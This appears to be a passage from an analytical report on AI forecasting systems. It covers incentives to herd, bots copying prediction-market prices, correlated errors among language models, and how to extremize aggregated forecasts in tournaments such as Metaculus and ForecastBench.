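The analogy is strongest when nobody will see the outcome for years. A customer who asks two start-ups about the rate of colds in 2040 may judge the answers partly by how sensible they look. In the model by Marinovic and colleagues, a forecaster who cares only about reputation and whose judge never sees the outcome reports the prior. A company that sells long-range forecasts has a milder version of the same incentive, because it may lose the customer if it answers 40% and its rival answers 9%, whether or not 40% is right.

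Training could have a similar effect. People usually rate a model's answers before they know what happened, and if they mark down forecasts that seem odd, the model may learn to give expected ones. Alur and colleagues suspect that this stage of training causes models' habitual pull towards 50%. That pull differs from herding. If the consensus is 90% and a model's evidence supports 80%, the pull towards 50% would lower the forecast, while herding would raise it.

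Scored tournaments are a much poorer fit. Ottaviani and Sørensen find that forecasters report honestly if the judge commits in advance to grading forecasts by the size of their errors, as a scoring rule does. In their model, forecasters still shade their reports even when the judge looks at many forecasts, as long as the judge is still trying to work out what the forecaster privately knew. But someone with scores on 297 questions, as in Metaculus' spring 2026 tournament, has little need to judge a bot by whether it agreed with the others.

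A public ranking may only replace one pressure with another, though. Witkowski and colleagues note that recruiters use Kaggle to hire the developers of the best-performing algorithms. A developer who hopes for such an offer cares about reputation but has to finish near the top to get one, which brings back the contest's incentive to stand out.

Even outside tournaments, reputation does not necessarily push AI companies towards the consensus. A developer can learn how accurate its system is by running it on thousands of past questions, which an analyst early in a career cannot do. If customers don't have those results, the developer is like Trueman's analysts, who know their own ability and can gain by seeming confident enough to disagree. The incentives to follow the consensus and to depart from it both weaken if customers can run the same tests, because they don't have to guess how skilled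 the system is.

Many AI forecasters learn from similar data and use the same news, which can also explain their agreement, and more simply than concern for reputation does. In *Unanimously Bullish*, Zhang (2026) asked three language models whether to buy or sell the same stocks. Their errors had a correlation of 0.96, although none of the models had access to the others' answers.

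## AI forecasters that copy others or share the same errors

Ten matching forecasts from AI systems contain less information than they seem to if the systems agree because they read the same market price or learned from similar data. An organiser can prevent copying by hiding the price from them, but models that have learned the same mistakes will still make them.

### Copying a market price

Many tournament questions also appear on a prediction market. A bot that searches for news about such a question can find the market, and the easiest way to use it is to report the price. The bot may not need to search, though. Paleka and colleagues point to a question on Manifold, a play-money market, about whether AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. People had been betting on it and explaining their reasoning since May 2023, so later models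 may have been trained on those forecasts.

A model that mostly copies the market price can still be reporting its honest best forecast. Suppose market prices typically miss the true probability by 10 percentage points, the model's own forecasts miss it by 30, and the two errors are independent. The most accurate weighted average gives the price 90% of the weight. If the model would say 70% by itself and the price is 50%, its best forecast is 52%, and reporting that is not herding. But someone who knows the price learns very little from a forecast of 52%, and would have learned more from the original 70%.

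Copies also distort averages. If the market price is 60%, four bots copy it, and a fifth that has not seen it forecasts 80%, the average of the five is 64%. But the five forecasts draw on only two sources of information, and weighting those equally would give 70%.

Much of the evidence on copying comes from ForecastBench. Half of its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and its main competition gives entrants the price from ten days before forecasts are due. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, 2025) reported that several models copied this price. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. They matched the price exactly on 26 of 122 questions and differed from it by a median of half a percentage point. This was enough to put GPT-4.5 ahead of several newer language models on market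 questions, although it would have done better by copying an up-to-date price.

Copying the market price was already hard to beat in the first results of *ForecastBench* (2024). An automatic entry that did this had a Brier score of 0.059 on market questions (lower is better), compared with 0.062 for the superforecasters' median and 0.085 for GPT-4o when its prompt included a price. Part of this advantage came from the scoring. Paleka and colleagues note that the benchmark scored unresolved questions against the crowd's forecast, which a copier matches automatically.

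*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, calculated how a forecaster that only copied market prices would score on ForecastBench. The benchmark now uses an index on which always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. In August 2026, submitting the supplied price unchanged would have scored about 70.9 on market questions. Of the 273 leaderboard entries, 204 scored no higher than that. The superforecasters' median was 4.7 points above the copier's score, and Cassi AI's leading system was 5.7 points above it.

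In a stricter test, Dominus compared 527 forecasters with the market price on the questions each had answered. After correcting for the number of tests, it found that 442 were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better. The test is slightly harsh because it uses the market price on the day forecasts were due, while entrants had been given an older price. A forecaster that copied the older price exactly would have scored about 0.008 Brier points worse than the market.

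The score for copying the market depends on the questions, so an organiser who wants to know how much entrants add to the market has to recalculate that score for each set. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* reports a score of about 81.5 on its own selection from ForecastBench.

A forecast can also match the market price without being a copy. In Dominus's data, 77 of 531 sets of forecasts had a correlation above 0.95 with the market price, and one anonymous entry near the top of the leaderboard was within half a percentage point of that price on 67% of questions. But half of the market questions had a price within five points of 0% or 100%, where anyone who knows the basic facts will give a forecast close to the market price. The superforecasters had seen prices too, and one wrote that a price of 36% seemed about right, which could be a copy or a considered judgement.

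A better test is to combine the forecast with the market price and check whether the result is more accurate than the price alone. It won't be if the forecast is a pure copy. Alur and colleagues calculated which weights on the market price and their own system's forecast best predicted the outcomes. On a set of questions from heavily traded markets, the market was more accurate than their system, but the AI forecast still received about a third of the weight, and the combination was more accurate than either. Their system therefore added something that the price lacked.

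### Showing models the consensus

Researchers can measure the effect of a consensus by asking for forecasts with and without it. An early experiment (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024, *Wisdom of the silicon crowd*) used questions from a Metaculus tournament with 925 human forecasters. GPT-4 and Claude 2 each made a forecast, saw the human median and revised their answer. The revised forecasts were 17% to 28% more accurate, so the median contained information the models lacked. But a plain average of the human median and the model's first forecast was more accurate than the model's revision.

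ForecastBench's more recent runs show a similar pattern. The benchmark gives its own baseline models the same questions twice, once with the market price in the prompt and once without. Dominus found that including the price improved 29 of 30 runs and raised the median score from 51.5, barely better than always answering 50%, to 68.1. Copying the price exactly would have scored 70.9, so the models, which had no search tools, made their forecasts less accurate on average by departing from it.

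In both experiments the consensus was real and usually good, so moving towards it was sensible. An experimenter could test whether a model defers too much by showing it a price that is wrong by a known amount, along with evidence against that price.

### Three models on 568 questions

Models make similar errors even when they can't see the price. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no Metaculus questions that had resolved between 2019 and 2025. The prompt contained only the question and its background. Spiro defined a model's error as its probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The correlation between models' errors was 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude and about 0.75 for the other two pairs, with a mean of 0.77.

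Some of the models were newer than many of the questions and may have known the answers, so Spiro repeated the calculation without the 154 questions on which all three models were almost certain and right. The mean was then 0.78. Spiro concludes that the three models behave like "a single oracle with noise".

One way to express such a figure is as an effective number of forecasters. Suppose N forecasts have errors of the same typical size, and every pair of errors has correlation ρ. The variance of the error in their average is then the same as for

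N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent forecasts. With no correlation this equals N, and with perfect correlation it equals 1. As N grows, it approaches 1/ρ, so adding more forecasters of the same kind soon stops helping. For three models and a correlation of 0.77, the formula gives 1.18. Spiro's own figure is about 1.3, which is what the formula gives for an unlimited number of such models.

### Why errors correlate even when forecasters are independent

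A correlation of 0.77 sounds like strong evidence that the models share mistakes, but much of it would appear even if they did not. Let π be the true probability of an event, p the forecast and o the outcome. The error is

p − o = (p − π) + (π − o).

The first part is the forecaster's own mistake. The second is the randomness of the event, which is the same for everyone who forecasts it.

Suppose every event has a true probability of 50%, and two forecasters each add independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The outcome has a variance of 0.25 and each forecaster's noise has a variance of 0.01, so their errors have a correlation of 0.25/0.26 = 0.96. By the formula above, the two would count as 1.02 forecasters. Yet averaging their forecasts halves the part of the Brier loss that better forecasting could remove, from 0.01 to 0.005, as expected for two independent forecasters.

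Better forecasters look worse on this measure. The correlation is 1 if both forecasters are perfect, and it falls to 0.74 if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3.

The figures in Spiro's paper allow a rough correction. The three models had Brier scores between 0.161 and 0.183, and their errors had a variance of about 0.16 after allowing for each model's average bias. The Metaculus community's Brier score on the same questions was 0.084. If that score measures how unpredictable the events were, the errors of completely independent models would still have had a correlation of about 0.084/0.16, or 0.5.

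The observed 0.77 is well above that, so the models probably share mistakes. Subtracting 0.084 from both the variance and the covariance of the errors leaves a correlation of about 0.5 between the models' own mistakes. Three such models would be equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones instead of 1.18.

This estimate is sensitive to the assumed unpredictability of the events. The community makes mistakes too, so the events may have been more predictable than its score suggests. If the right figure is half as large, 0.042, the correlation between the models' mistakes rises to about 0.7. The community may also have seen later news than the models had, which would make the events less predictable for the models. If the right figure is 0.11, the correlation falls to about 0.3.

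All three models overestimated the chance of a Yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. The correlation understates this part of the problem, because an error that is the same on every question does not affect a correlation. Averaging the models cannot remove the error either, since they all err in the same direction.

Spiro compares the 0.77 with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people in a crowd, citing a 2014 paper by Mannes, Soll and Larrick, and concludes that the models' errors are three to five times as correlated. Spiro doesn't explain how the human range was calculated or what kind of question it covers, and it is probably not comparable. On Spiro's questions, with 0.084 of unavoidable variance, people with independent mistakes would show a correlation as low as 0.3 only if their average Brier score was at least 0.28, which is worse than answering 50% every time. Such a low range would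 be more natural for estimates of quantities, such as a weight or a price, where the errors don't share a random outcome. A fair comparison would calculate both figures in the same way on the same questions.

Zhang's study of stock recommendations has a related problem. In calm markets, when all three models rated the same stock, they all recommended buying it 97% of the time. Models that nearly always recommend buying will be right or wrong together, depending on whether the stock rises or falls, so the correlation of 0.96 mostly reflects that they gave the same answer. It cannot show whether they shared a bias or had each found a good reason to buy.

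### Whether the models have influenced the human crowd

If people consult language models before they forecast, the models' mistakes could spread to the human consensus. Spiro tested for this on 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. Spiro compared the community's forecasts from just before that month with those from February 2023 onwards, to see whether they had moved towards the forecasts the language models would produce.

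The community forecast had moved towards the models, but it had also moved towards the truth, as one would expect when news arrives. Once Spiro controlled for that, each 10-point gap between the models and the community was associated with a shift of only 0.23 points towards the models. The 95% interval ran from −0.27 to 0.73, so the test did not detect an influence. If there were an effect of the estimated size, the test would have had only a 23% chance of detecting it.

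The timing is another weakness. The post-launch forecasts were made in early 2023, about two months after ChatGPT appeared, but Spiro used answers from 2024 and 2025 models, which those forecasters could not have consulted. The test would detect influence only if the original ChatGPT's answers leaned the same way as those of its successors.

Spiro also compared the models' average bias on five topics with the community's. Before ChatGPT, the two had a correlation of 0.87, so the models may have learned mistakes that people were already making. But five topics are too few to establish this, and the correlation narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance.

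### Better measures of shared error

The value of averaging can be calculated without any correlation between errors. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, use an identity that Krogh and Vedelsby published in the 1990s. For any set of forecasts,

Brier loss of the average = average Brier loss − average squared distance from the average forecast.

For example, suppose two forecasters give an event probabilities of 60% and 80%. If the event happens, their losses are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10, while the average forecast of 70% has a loss of 0.09. If it does not happen, their losses are 0.36 and 0.64, which average 0.50, while the average forecast has a loss of 0.49. The gain from averaging is 0.01 either way because it depends only on each forecast's distance from the average, which is 0.1, so the randomness of the outcome cannot distort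 the measure.

By this measure, combining current models gains little on some kinds of question. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) collected seven models' probabilities for a home win, a draw or an away win in 104 football matches. The average correlation between models' probabilities was 0.943. Averaging all seven improved the Brier score by only 0.0047 over the typical model, with individual scores, summed over the three results, between 0.506 and 0.546. Anyone who knows which team is stronger will favour the same side, so the high correlation is not necessarily a fault. But when models agree this closely, their average cannot be much better than one of them, whether they are right or share a mistake.

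A forecaster who adds random noise to every report increases the disagreement term in the identity, but also increases the average loss by at least as much. To be useful to a group, a new forecaster has to be reasonably accurate as well as different from the others.

Aitchison and colleagues tested both conditions together on 113 questions from Metaculus' AI tournament for the second quarter of 2025. They used five forecasts per question and tried every way of dividing them among five models, with at most three from any one model. The best team used two forecasts from a version of GPT-OSS-120B that they had trained for forecasting, and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 ranked third in accuracy by itself, but replacing it lowered the team's score the most, by about 1.7 points on a scale where 100 is perfect. Replacing Gemini or GPT-5 lowered the score by less than 0.1 points,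 because each could replace the other.

These differences are small for 113 questions, and the paper gives no confidence intervals. Aitchison and colleagues also chose the best team on the same questions they used to score it, so some of its lead is probably due to luck.

Another approach is to learn each model's weight from data. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, fitted a logistic regression to 15 models' forecasts on 160 Manifold questions, then tested it on 94 questions that had resolved after the models' training data ended. The regression's Brier score was 0.241, compared with 0.313 for a simple average. Models whose squared errors had less in common with the others' tended to get larger weights (a rank correlation of 0.48), while the weights were almost unrelated to the models' accuracy. Douven concludes that the regression was exploiting independent errors.

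At least part of the gain has a simpler explanation. The regression could have achieved most of it by pulling overconfident forecasts towards 50%. Always answering 50% scores 0.25; the simple average did worse than that, and the regression did only slightly better. Douven's simplest formula, which depends only on the difference between two models' forecasts, scored 0.243 on the same questions, and it always gives a probability between 27% and 73%.

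Using squared errors does not remove the outcome problem either. If every event has a true probability of 70% and two forecasters add independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, their squared errors still have a correlation of about 0.8, because both do badly whenever the less likely result occurs. A researcher could instead correlate the forecasts' distances from a good market price on the same day. All the forecasters would still share any error in the price, but that error would usually be much smaller than the randomness of a yes-or-no outcome.

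### Copies of one model

The most direct evidence that training causes shared errors comes from factual questions, where the answer is fixed and doesn't depend on chance. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, simulated a market of ten agents that all ran on the same small model, Llama 3.1 8B. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Each had one correct and one incorrect answer, and none was about a future event.

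The agents traded in turn over three rounds, betting on an answer when they were more confident in it than the market price implied. Their errors had a correlation of 0.70, which makes ten agents equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. The market was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single agent working alone, at 70.2%. As expected, markets with 5, 20 or 40 agents did about equally well, because at that correlation no number of agents is equivalent to more than 1/0.70, or 1.43, independent ones.

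The agents could see the price before they bet, so some of this agreement may have come from copying. But Begin and colleagues also ran models separately, with no market, and copies of Llama still had a correlation of 0.59. Across four model families, the average correlation was 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between models from different families. At a correlation of 0.40, ten agents would be worth about 2.2 independent ones, compared with 1.4 at 0.68.

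To find the cause, the researchers compared Tulu 3 models before and after preference training, which teaches a model to favour the answers that people or other models prefer. The correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the 70-billion-parameter model. A third pair of models showed a larger increase, but its starting version was barely better than guessing, so the Tulu results are more reliable.

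These increases are for repeated runs of one model, and they may mostly mean that the model became more consistent. If a model has a 70% chance of answering each question correctly, independently on every run, its copies' errors are uncorrelated and a majority vote among many copies would nearly always be right. If it instead gives the same answer on every run and is right on 70% of questions, its copies' errors have a correlation of 1 and voting doesn't improve accuracy. Preference training seems to move models from the first kind towards the second. Begin and colleagues' results fit this reading. When they raised the sampling setting that makes Llama's answers more varied, the correlation between its copies fell from 0.85 to 0.54, with almost no change in accuracy.

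The Tulu experiment therefore does not show that preference training makes different companies' models more alike. Its result matters most for systems that run one model several times and combine the answers, as Metaculus' baseline bots do. Combining the answers averages out the variation between runs but does not remove errors the model makes every time.

Giving agents different instructions can reduce the correlation somewhat. When Begin and colleagues gave the ten agents different roles, such as a sceptic or a subject specialist, it fell from 0.60 to 0.44 with no loss of accuracy. TruthfulQA may exaggerate all of these correlations, because it was built from questions that many people get wrong, and models learn from what people write. It is still unknown how far the figures apply to forecasts of future events.

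### Models from different companies

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined many more models, again on questions with known answers. They used multiple-choice tests and counted how often two models picked the same wrong answer when both were wrong. This avoids confusing shared mistakes with shared knowledge, since two good models will agree on most questions by being right.

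| Source of answers | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected if wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models agreed more often when they came from the same company or had the same underlying architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often with each other, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for those similarities. If this is also true in forecasting, the bots at the top of a leaderboard will have the most mistakes in common.

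However, random choice is a low baseline because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. If the three wrong options on a question attract 70%, 20% and 10% of mistakes, two models that err independently will still agree 54% of the time when both are wrong. Comparing agreement across pairs of models is therefore more informative than comparing it with random choice. The measure also doesn't work for yes-or-no forecasts, because two models that are both wrong must have given the same answer.

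Human forecasters may make different errors from AI forecasters. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* combined the judgments of human experts and three Llama 2 models on a test of predicting the results of neuroscience experiments. The models were more accurate than the experts but agreed more with one another than with the experts. Adding a human improved every team of models when answers were weighted by confidence, but did not always help without the weights.

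### Trying to be different with the same model

Shared training is a particular problem in contests that reward standing out. As Kim and colleagues note, Raghavan (2024) analysed a game that rewards being both accurate and different, and found that a competitor can do better with a less accurate model than with the one its rivals use. A developer could instead tell the usual model to avoid the popular answer, but rivals using that model may do the same, and their answers could still match.

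A small experiment from November 2026 suggests how this might go wrong. In *Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026), 11 AI agents played a game in which they all chose side A or B at the same time. Agents on the less crowded side won a point, and the others lost one. The agents could see which side had won the last three rounds. Some ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest on the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

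A single Pro agent beat the others by 0.11 points per round, though this could easily have been chance. With two or three Pro agents, the advantage disappeared. With six, the Pro agents lost an average of 0.46 points per round, while the weaker agents lost 0.13. The Pro agents' choices had a correlation of 0.22 to 0.25, while the Flash-Lite agents' choices had almost none.

Chong and colleagues call this herding, but the agents had no current consensus to follow. One would expect this result if the Pro agents reasoned from the same history to the same conclusion about three-quarters of the time. Six of 11 agents are a majority, so when all six choose the same side, they all lose, however good their reasoning would have been for one agent alone.

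The researchers also gave every agent a private random number to help it vary its choices. This lowered the correlation between Pro agents in two of the three group sizes but did not restore their advantage, and few choices followed the number. The experiment used one pair of models, with one to three runs for each combination, and the task was not forecasting. The equivalent problem in a forecasting contest would be several developers asking the same model for a bold, unpopular prediction and receiving the same one.

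## Extremizing averages of strategic or correlated forecasts

An organiser who collects many forecasts usually publishes a single number, such as their average or median. If the forecasters are honest and know different things, that number tends to be too close to 50%, so many aggregators extremize it, moving it towards 0% or 100% to compensate. The right amount of extremizing depends on how much evidence the forecasters share and on their incentives when reporting.

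### Why an average of honest forecasts is too cautious

*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron et al., 2014) argues that average forecasts tend to be too close to 50% because of random error and missing evidence. A probability can't exceed 100%, so random error near the top of the scale can lower a forecast more than it can raise it. Suppose the evidence supports 90%, or odds of 9 to 1. If one forecaster overstates the odds fourfold and another understates them fourfold, they report 97.3% and 69.2%, which average to 83.3% rather than 90%. The median of a large group avoids this problem, because half the forecasters still report more than 90% and half report less.

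Missing evidence affects the median too. A forecaster who knows only part of the evidence should stay closer to 50% than someone who knows all of it. In *The Good Judgment Project*, Ungar, Mellors and colleagues (2012) distinguish this ignorance from uncertainty that nobody could remove. They think experts can do little better than a newspaper reader at forecasting exchange rates, so combining many forecasts should reveal little. But if someone has fixed an election in an obscure country, a few people know the result and most don't. If half a group knows nothing and says 50% while the other half says 90%, the average is only 70%.

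No average can lie outside the range of the individual forecasts. If everyone says 70%, any weighted average is also 70%, even if the group's combined evidence would justify 85%. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014) argue that an aggregate forecast should be able to fall outside that range, by an amount that depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps.

### Multiplying the average log-odds

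The usual method works with log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 at 50%, positive above it and negative below. For N forecasts, the aggregator publishes the probability whose log-odds are

a × (sum of the forecasters' log-odds) / N.

A factor of a = 1 leaves the average log-odds unchanged, a larger factor extremizes the result by moving it away from 50%, and a factor below 1 moves it towards 50%. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) derived a rule of this kind from a model of how experts estimate probabilities, and applied it to forecasts from more than 1,300 experts. Satopää and colleagues liked having only one parameter to fit because it leaves little room for overfitting.

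Ungar and colleagues used a close relative of this rule in the first year of the Good Judgment Project, when more than 2,000 people forecast dozens of political events. They averaged the probabilities and then multiplied the log-odds of that average by a factor between 3 and 4, which turns 70% into something between 93% and 97%. They also tried giving more weight to people who did well on tests of intelligence and knowledge, and discounting older forecasts. Of the three adjustments, extremizing helped most, though the paper shows the gain only in a plot. Teams of 15 to 20 people did worse than prediction markets when the researchers just averaged the members' forecasts, but better after all three adjustments. The plain median ranked second, close behind the extremized average.

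Extremizing each person's forecast before averaging worked much less well than extremizing the average, partly because a report of 0% or 100% has infinite log-odds. The same problem affects anyone who averages log-odds in a contest with a single prize, where entrants have a reason to report exactly those values. A single report of 100% makes the average infinite, so the aggregator has to cap the reports or average the probabilities first.

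*Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* objects that the extremizing factor is one more parameter the aggregator has to choose. A factor that did best on past questions will look better on those than on new ones. Ungar and colleagues themselves doubted that a factor of 3 to 4 was right for every problem.

### The same 70% from different evidence

Suppose an event starts with a 50% chance, and two honest forecasters with independent evidence each say 70%. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by 7/3. Together they give odds of 49/9, or a probability of 84.5%, which is what the rule produces with a = 2. If both forecasters had read the same article and nothing else, the second forecast would add no information, and the right answer would be 70%, which the rule produces with a = 1.

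Most cases fall between fully shared and fully independent evidence. If each forecaster's evidence is a measurement with normally distributed error, all the measurements are equally precise, and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the right extremizing factor is the effective number of forecasters, N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ). With ρ = 0.5, two forecasts of 70% justify a combined forecast of 75.6%, and ten justify 82%. Ten with fully independent evidence would justify 99.98%. Here ρ is the correlation between errors in the underlying evidence. An organiser can't substitute the correlation between the forecasts' errors, because that includes the shared randomness of the outcome.

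Ungar and colleagues suggest that if everyone gives the same forecast, the aggregator should perhaps not extremize at all. But the two forecasters in the example both say 70% whether their evidence is independent or identical, so their agreement doesn't show which it is. Exact agreement among a hundred people would be a better sign of shared evidence, since independent evidence would rarely lead them all to the same number.

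Incentives change the factor as well. The table keeps the forecasters' beliefs at 70% and changes only what they report.

| Both report | Published with a = 2 | Right factor, independent evidence | Right factor, identical evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (hedged) | 69% | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| 70% (honest) | 84.5% | 2 | 1 |
| 80% (exaggerated) | 94% | 1.2 | 0.6 |

If the evidence is independent, the right answer is 84.5%, but an aggregator with a = 2 publishes 94% when both forecasters exaggerate and 69% when both hedge. The error is worst when the forecasters exaggerate and share their evidence. The right answer is then 70%, so publishing 94% adds about 0.058 to the expected Brier loss, while publishing their 80% unchanged would add 0.01.

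An extremizing factor fitted to past results reflects all of these influences at once. The Good Judgment forecasters were not paid for accuracy. The organisers encouraged them to minimise their Brier scores, but a public leaderboard listed the most successful. If the leaderboard led some of them to exaggerate, their honest forecasts would have needed a factor larger than 3 to 4.

There is little reason to expect that factor to suit AI entrants. If ten bots read the same news summary and honestly forecast 70%, a factor of 3 raises their average to 93% without any new evidence. The right factor may also vary between AI systems and change when a developer retrains one, since Turtel and colleagues found that the training reward affected calibration.

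### Moving an average back towards the base rate

In the example above, 50% was the probability before anyone had any evidence. When the starting point is different, the aggregator should push away from that, as *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* notes, and not simply towards the nearest end of the scale. The published log-odds become

prior log-odds + a × (average log-odds − prior log-odds).

Suppose 33% of questions resolve Yes, as in Metaculus' spring 2026 tournament, and two forecasters with independent evidence each give a question a 45% chance of Yes. Because both found evidence that Yes is likelier than usual, their combined evidence supports 58%. An aggregator who squares the odds without allowing for the base rate publishes 40%, below both forecasts.

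*Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* defines extremizing as moving the average forecast away from the base rate, and introduces "antiextremizing" for making the average less extreme. On several public datasets, the paper's method antiextremized in 18% to 73% of cases, so an aggregator who always extremizes would often move the average in the opposite direction. Antiextremizing was needed more often when the forecasts fell on both sides of the base rate.

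Even when forecasters are honest and their evidence is independent, the average of their forecasts can be too far from the base rate. If the base rate is 10% and two forecasters give 2% and 40%, their average is 21%. But the first forecaster's evidence against the event is almost as strong as the second's evidence for it, so the combined answer is 10.9%, which is most of the way back to the base rate.

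Averaging probabilities causes the problem in this case. The average log-odds correspond to 10.4%, and doubling their distance from the base rate gives the right answer. An aggregator can therefore avoid some antiextremizing by averaging log-odds instead. But when two forecasters exaggerate on identical evidence, the aggregator needs a factor below 1 with either average.

### When competition makes the average better

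Exaggeration can also help the aggregator. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Pfeifer (2013) show in *The Wisdom of Competitive Crowds* that a contest can make the crowd's average more accurate than honest forecasts would, because competitors put more weight on their private information.

Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, applied to the earlier example of economists forecasting growth, shows why. An honest economist there gives equal weight to a private signal and to the shared expectation of 2%. This is right for one person, but averaging many honest forecasts is wasteful. The private errors largely cancel out, while each forecast still carries half the weight of the shared starting point. If an aggregator averages N forecasts that each give their signal a weight w, the mean squared error is

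(1 − w)² + w²/N,

and the best weight is N/(N + 1). Entrants in a large contest use a weight of about 0.62, which is closer to the best one for any group of two or more. The table also includes economists who shade their forecasts to protect their reputations before a judge who expects honesty.

| Forecasts averaged | Reputation (w = 0.25) | Honest (w = 0.5) | Contest (w = 0.62) | Best possible weight |
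|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.625 | 0.500 | 0.528 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.594 | 0.375 | 0.337 | 0.333 |
| 10 | 0.569 | 0.275 | 0.184 | 0.091 |

Each contest entrant is slightly less accurate than an honest economist, but the average forecast of ten entrants has a third less squared error. The average forecast of ten reputation-minded economists is less accurate than a single honest forecast.

The benefit requires entrants to have private information with mostly independent errors. If the errors were perfectly correlated, averaging would not cancel any of them, and the contest would raise the crowd's error from 0.5 to 0.528. With the weights held at 0.5 and 0.62, the contest's advantage over honesty for a very large group disappears at a correlation of about 0.79. Entrants who knew about the correlation would probably choose other weights, so this threshold is only a rough guide.

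The aggregator must also be using a plain average. With ten economists, an aggregator who knew they were honest could multiply the average's distance from 2% by 1.82 and get the lowest possible error, 0.091. An aggregator who knew the contest weights could get the same error with a factor of 1.47. Competition is therefore a partial substitute for extremizing, useful mainly to an organiser who doesn't know how far to extremize.

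Finally, the reports must still reveal how strong each entrant's information is. In this model they do, because each forecast varies smoothly with the entrant's signal. In a contest on one yes-or-no question, entrants may all report 0% or 100%, so the average shows only what share of them lean each way. Entrants who pick 0% or 100% at random to increase their variance add only noise.

*WOMAC* (Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proposes scoring entrants against a crowd aggregate. An organiser who does this also needs to consider the conditions above, since a distorted aggregate would distort the scores.

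The independence condition is doubtful for AI entrants. A contest could push developers to find data that others lack, which would improve the crowd's forecast. It could also lead them to exaggerate forecasts based on the same models and news services, which would make the average more extreme without adding information.

### How AI ensembles combine their forecasts

Most AI forecasting systems average forecasts at least twice. A bot combines several runs or models into one forecast, and an organiser may then combine the bots' forecasts. In Metaculus' *FutureEval spring results*, the bot teams use the median for yes-or-no questions and don't extremize it. The highest-placed open-source bot, nostreambot, also takes the median of forecasts from several companies' models. It includes xAI's Grok because Grok's answers are less correlated with the other models' answers.

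Developers disagree about whether to extremize. *Strategy advice from AI forecasting bot makers spring 2026* collects the 37 replies Metaculus received when it asked bot makers what others should learn from their experience. Metaculus lists extremizing and similar adjustments among the contested topics, alongside advice to avoid overconfidence. Many of the bot makers could not run extensive comparisons, so the disagreement may partly reflect luck on small sets of questions.

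They may also address different problems. Five runs of one model on the same news summary all use the same evidence, so their average doesn't need extremizing to make up for evidence that some runs lack. The model may still be consistently too cautious, which a developer can correct by multiplying the log-odds by a factor above one. The arithmetic is the same as for pooling evidence, but this factor depends on how cautious the model is and should stay the same however many runs the developer adds. The correction may also make a newer model's forecasts worse, as Platt scaling did for the forecaster built on GPT-5.1.

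If both the developer and the organiser make the correction, the published forecast can be too extreme. Suppose two models with independent evidence each say 60% out of habit when their evidence supports 70%. Their developers square the odds, which raises both forecasts to 69%. An organiser who then uses a = 2 publishes 83.5%, close to the right answer of 84.5%. But if the organiser had fitted the factor to uncorrected bots, it would be about 4.2 and the published figure would be 97%. Organisers therefore have to refit the factor when entrants change how they process their forecasts.

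### Ten bots against 274

Metaculus' tournaments provide the best public evidence on how the size of an AI team affects its accuracy. Wilson reports that in summer 2026, a team of the top ten bots scored −0.26 against professional forecasters, while a team of all 274 scored −12.08. On this logarithmic scale, the larger team typically gave the actual outcome about 11% less probability than the professionals did, and the smaller team gave it about 0.3% less. Every team of 30 or more bots did worse than the top-ten team.

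The spring results were similar but more detailed. The top bot alone scored −4.51. Teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. A team of four scored highest, though the differences between these teams were well within the noise. Scores began to fall beyond ten bots and levelled off at around 50 bots.

Something about the additional bots besides correlated errors must be making the larger team perform worse. If all the bots were equally accurate and equally correlated, adding more would eventually stop improving the team's performance, but wouldn't reduce it.

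Metaculus suggests that differences in skill explain the result. It added the bots in order of rank, so each larger team included weaker bots. A median gives weak and strong bots equal weight. If ten good bots say 85% and thirty poor ones say 60%, the team's forecast is 60%.

Excessive caution could produce much of the gap even if the bots had enough information. If the true chance is 85% and the professionals forecast 85%, a bot team that forecasts 60% will score −14.9 on average, slightly worse than the full summer team did. Extremizing by a factor of about 4.3 would move the team's forecast to 85%. But if the weaker bots forecast 60% because they missed a crucial article, the same factor would also raise their 60% forecasts on questions where 60% was right.

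Numeric questions, which made up 31% of the spring tournament, add another possibility. For these, Metaculus averages the bots' probability distributions, and the average is usually wider than a good forecaster's own distribution, so it gives less probability to the true value even if its centre is right. A few bots with badly misplaced distributions make this worse.

More than a third of the spring entrants were Metaculus' own baseline bots, which all used the same prompt. Eleven of them ran on one older model, DeepSeek-R1, with different search tools. Such a group is weaker than the leaders and likely to make similar errors, and it can shift the median a long way. Correlation may therefore also have contributed, but we can't tell how much from the published scores.

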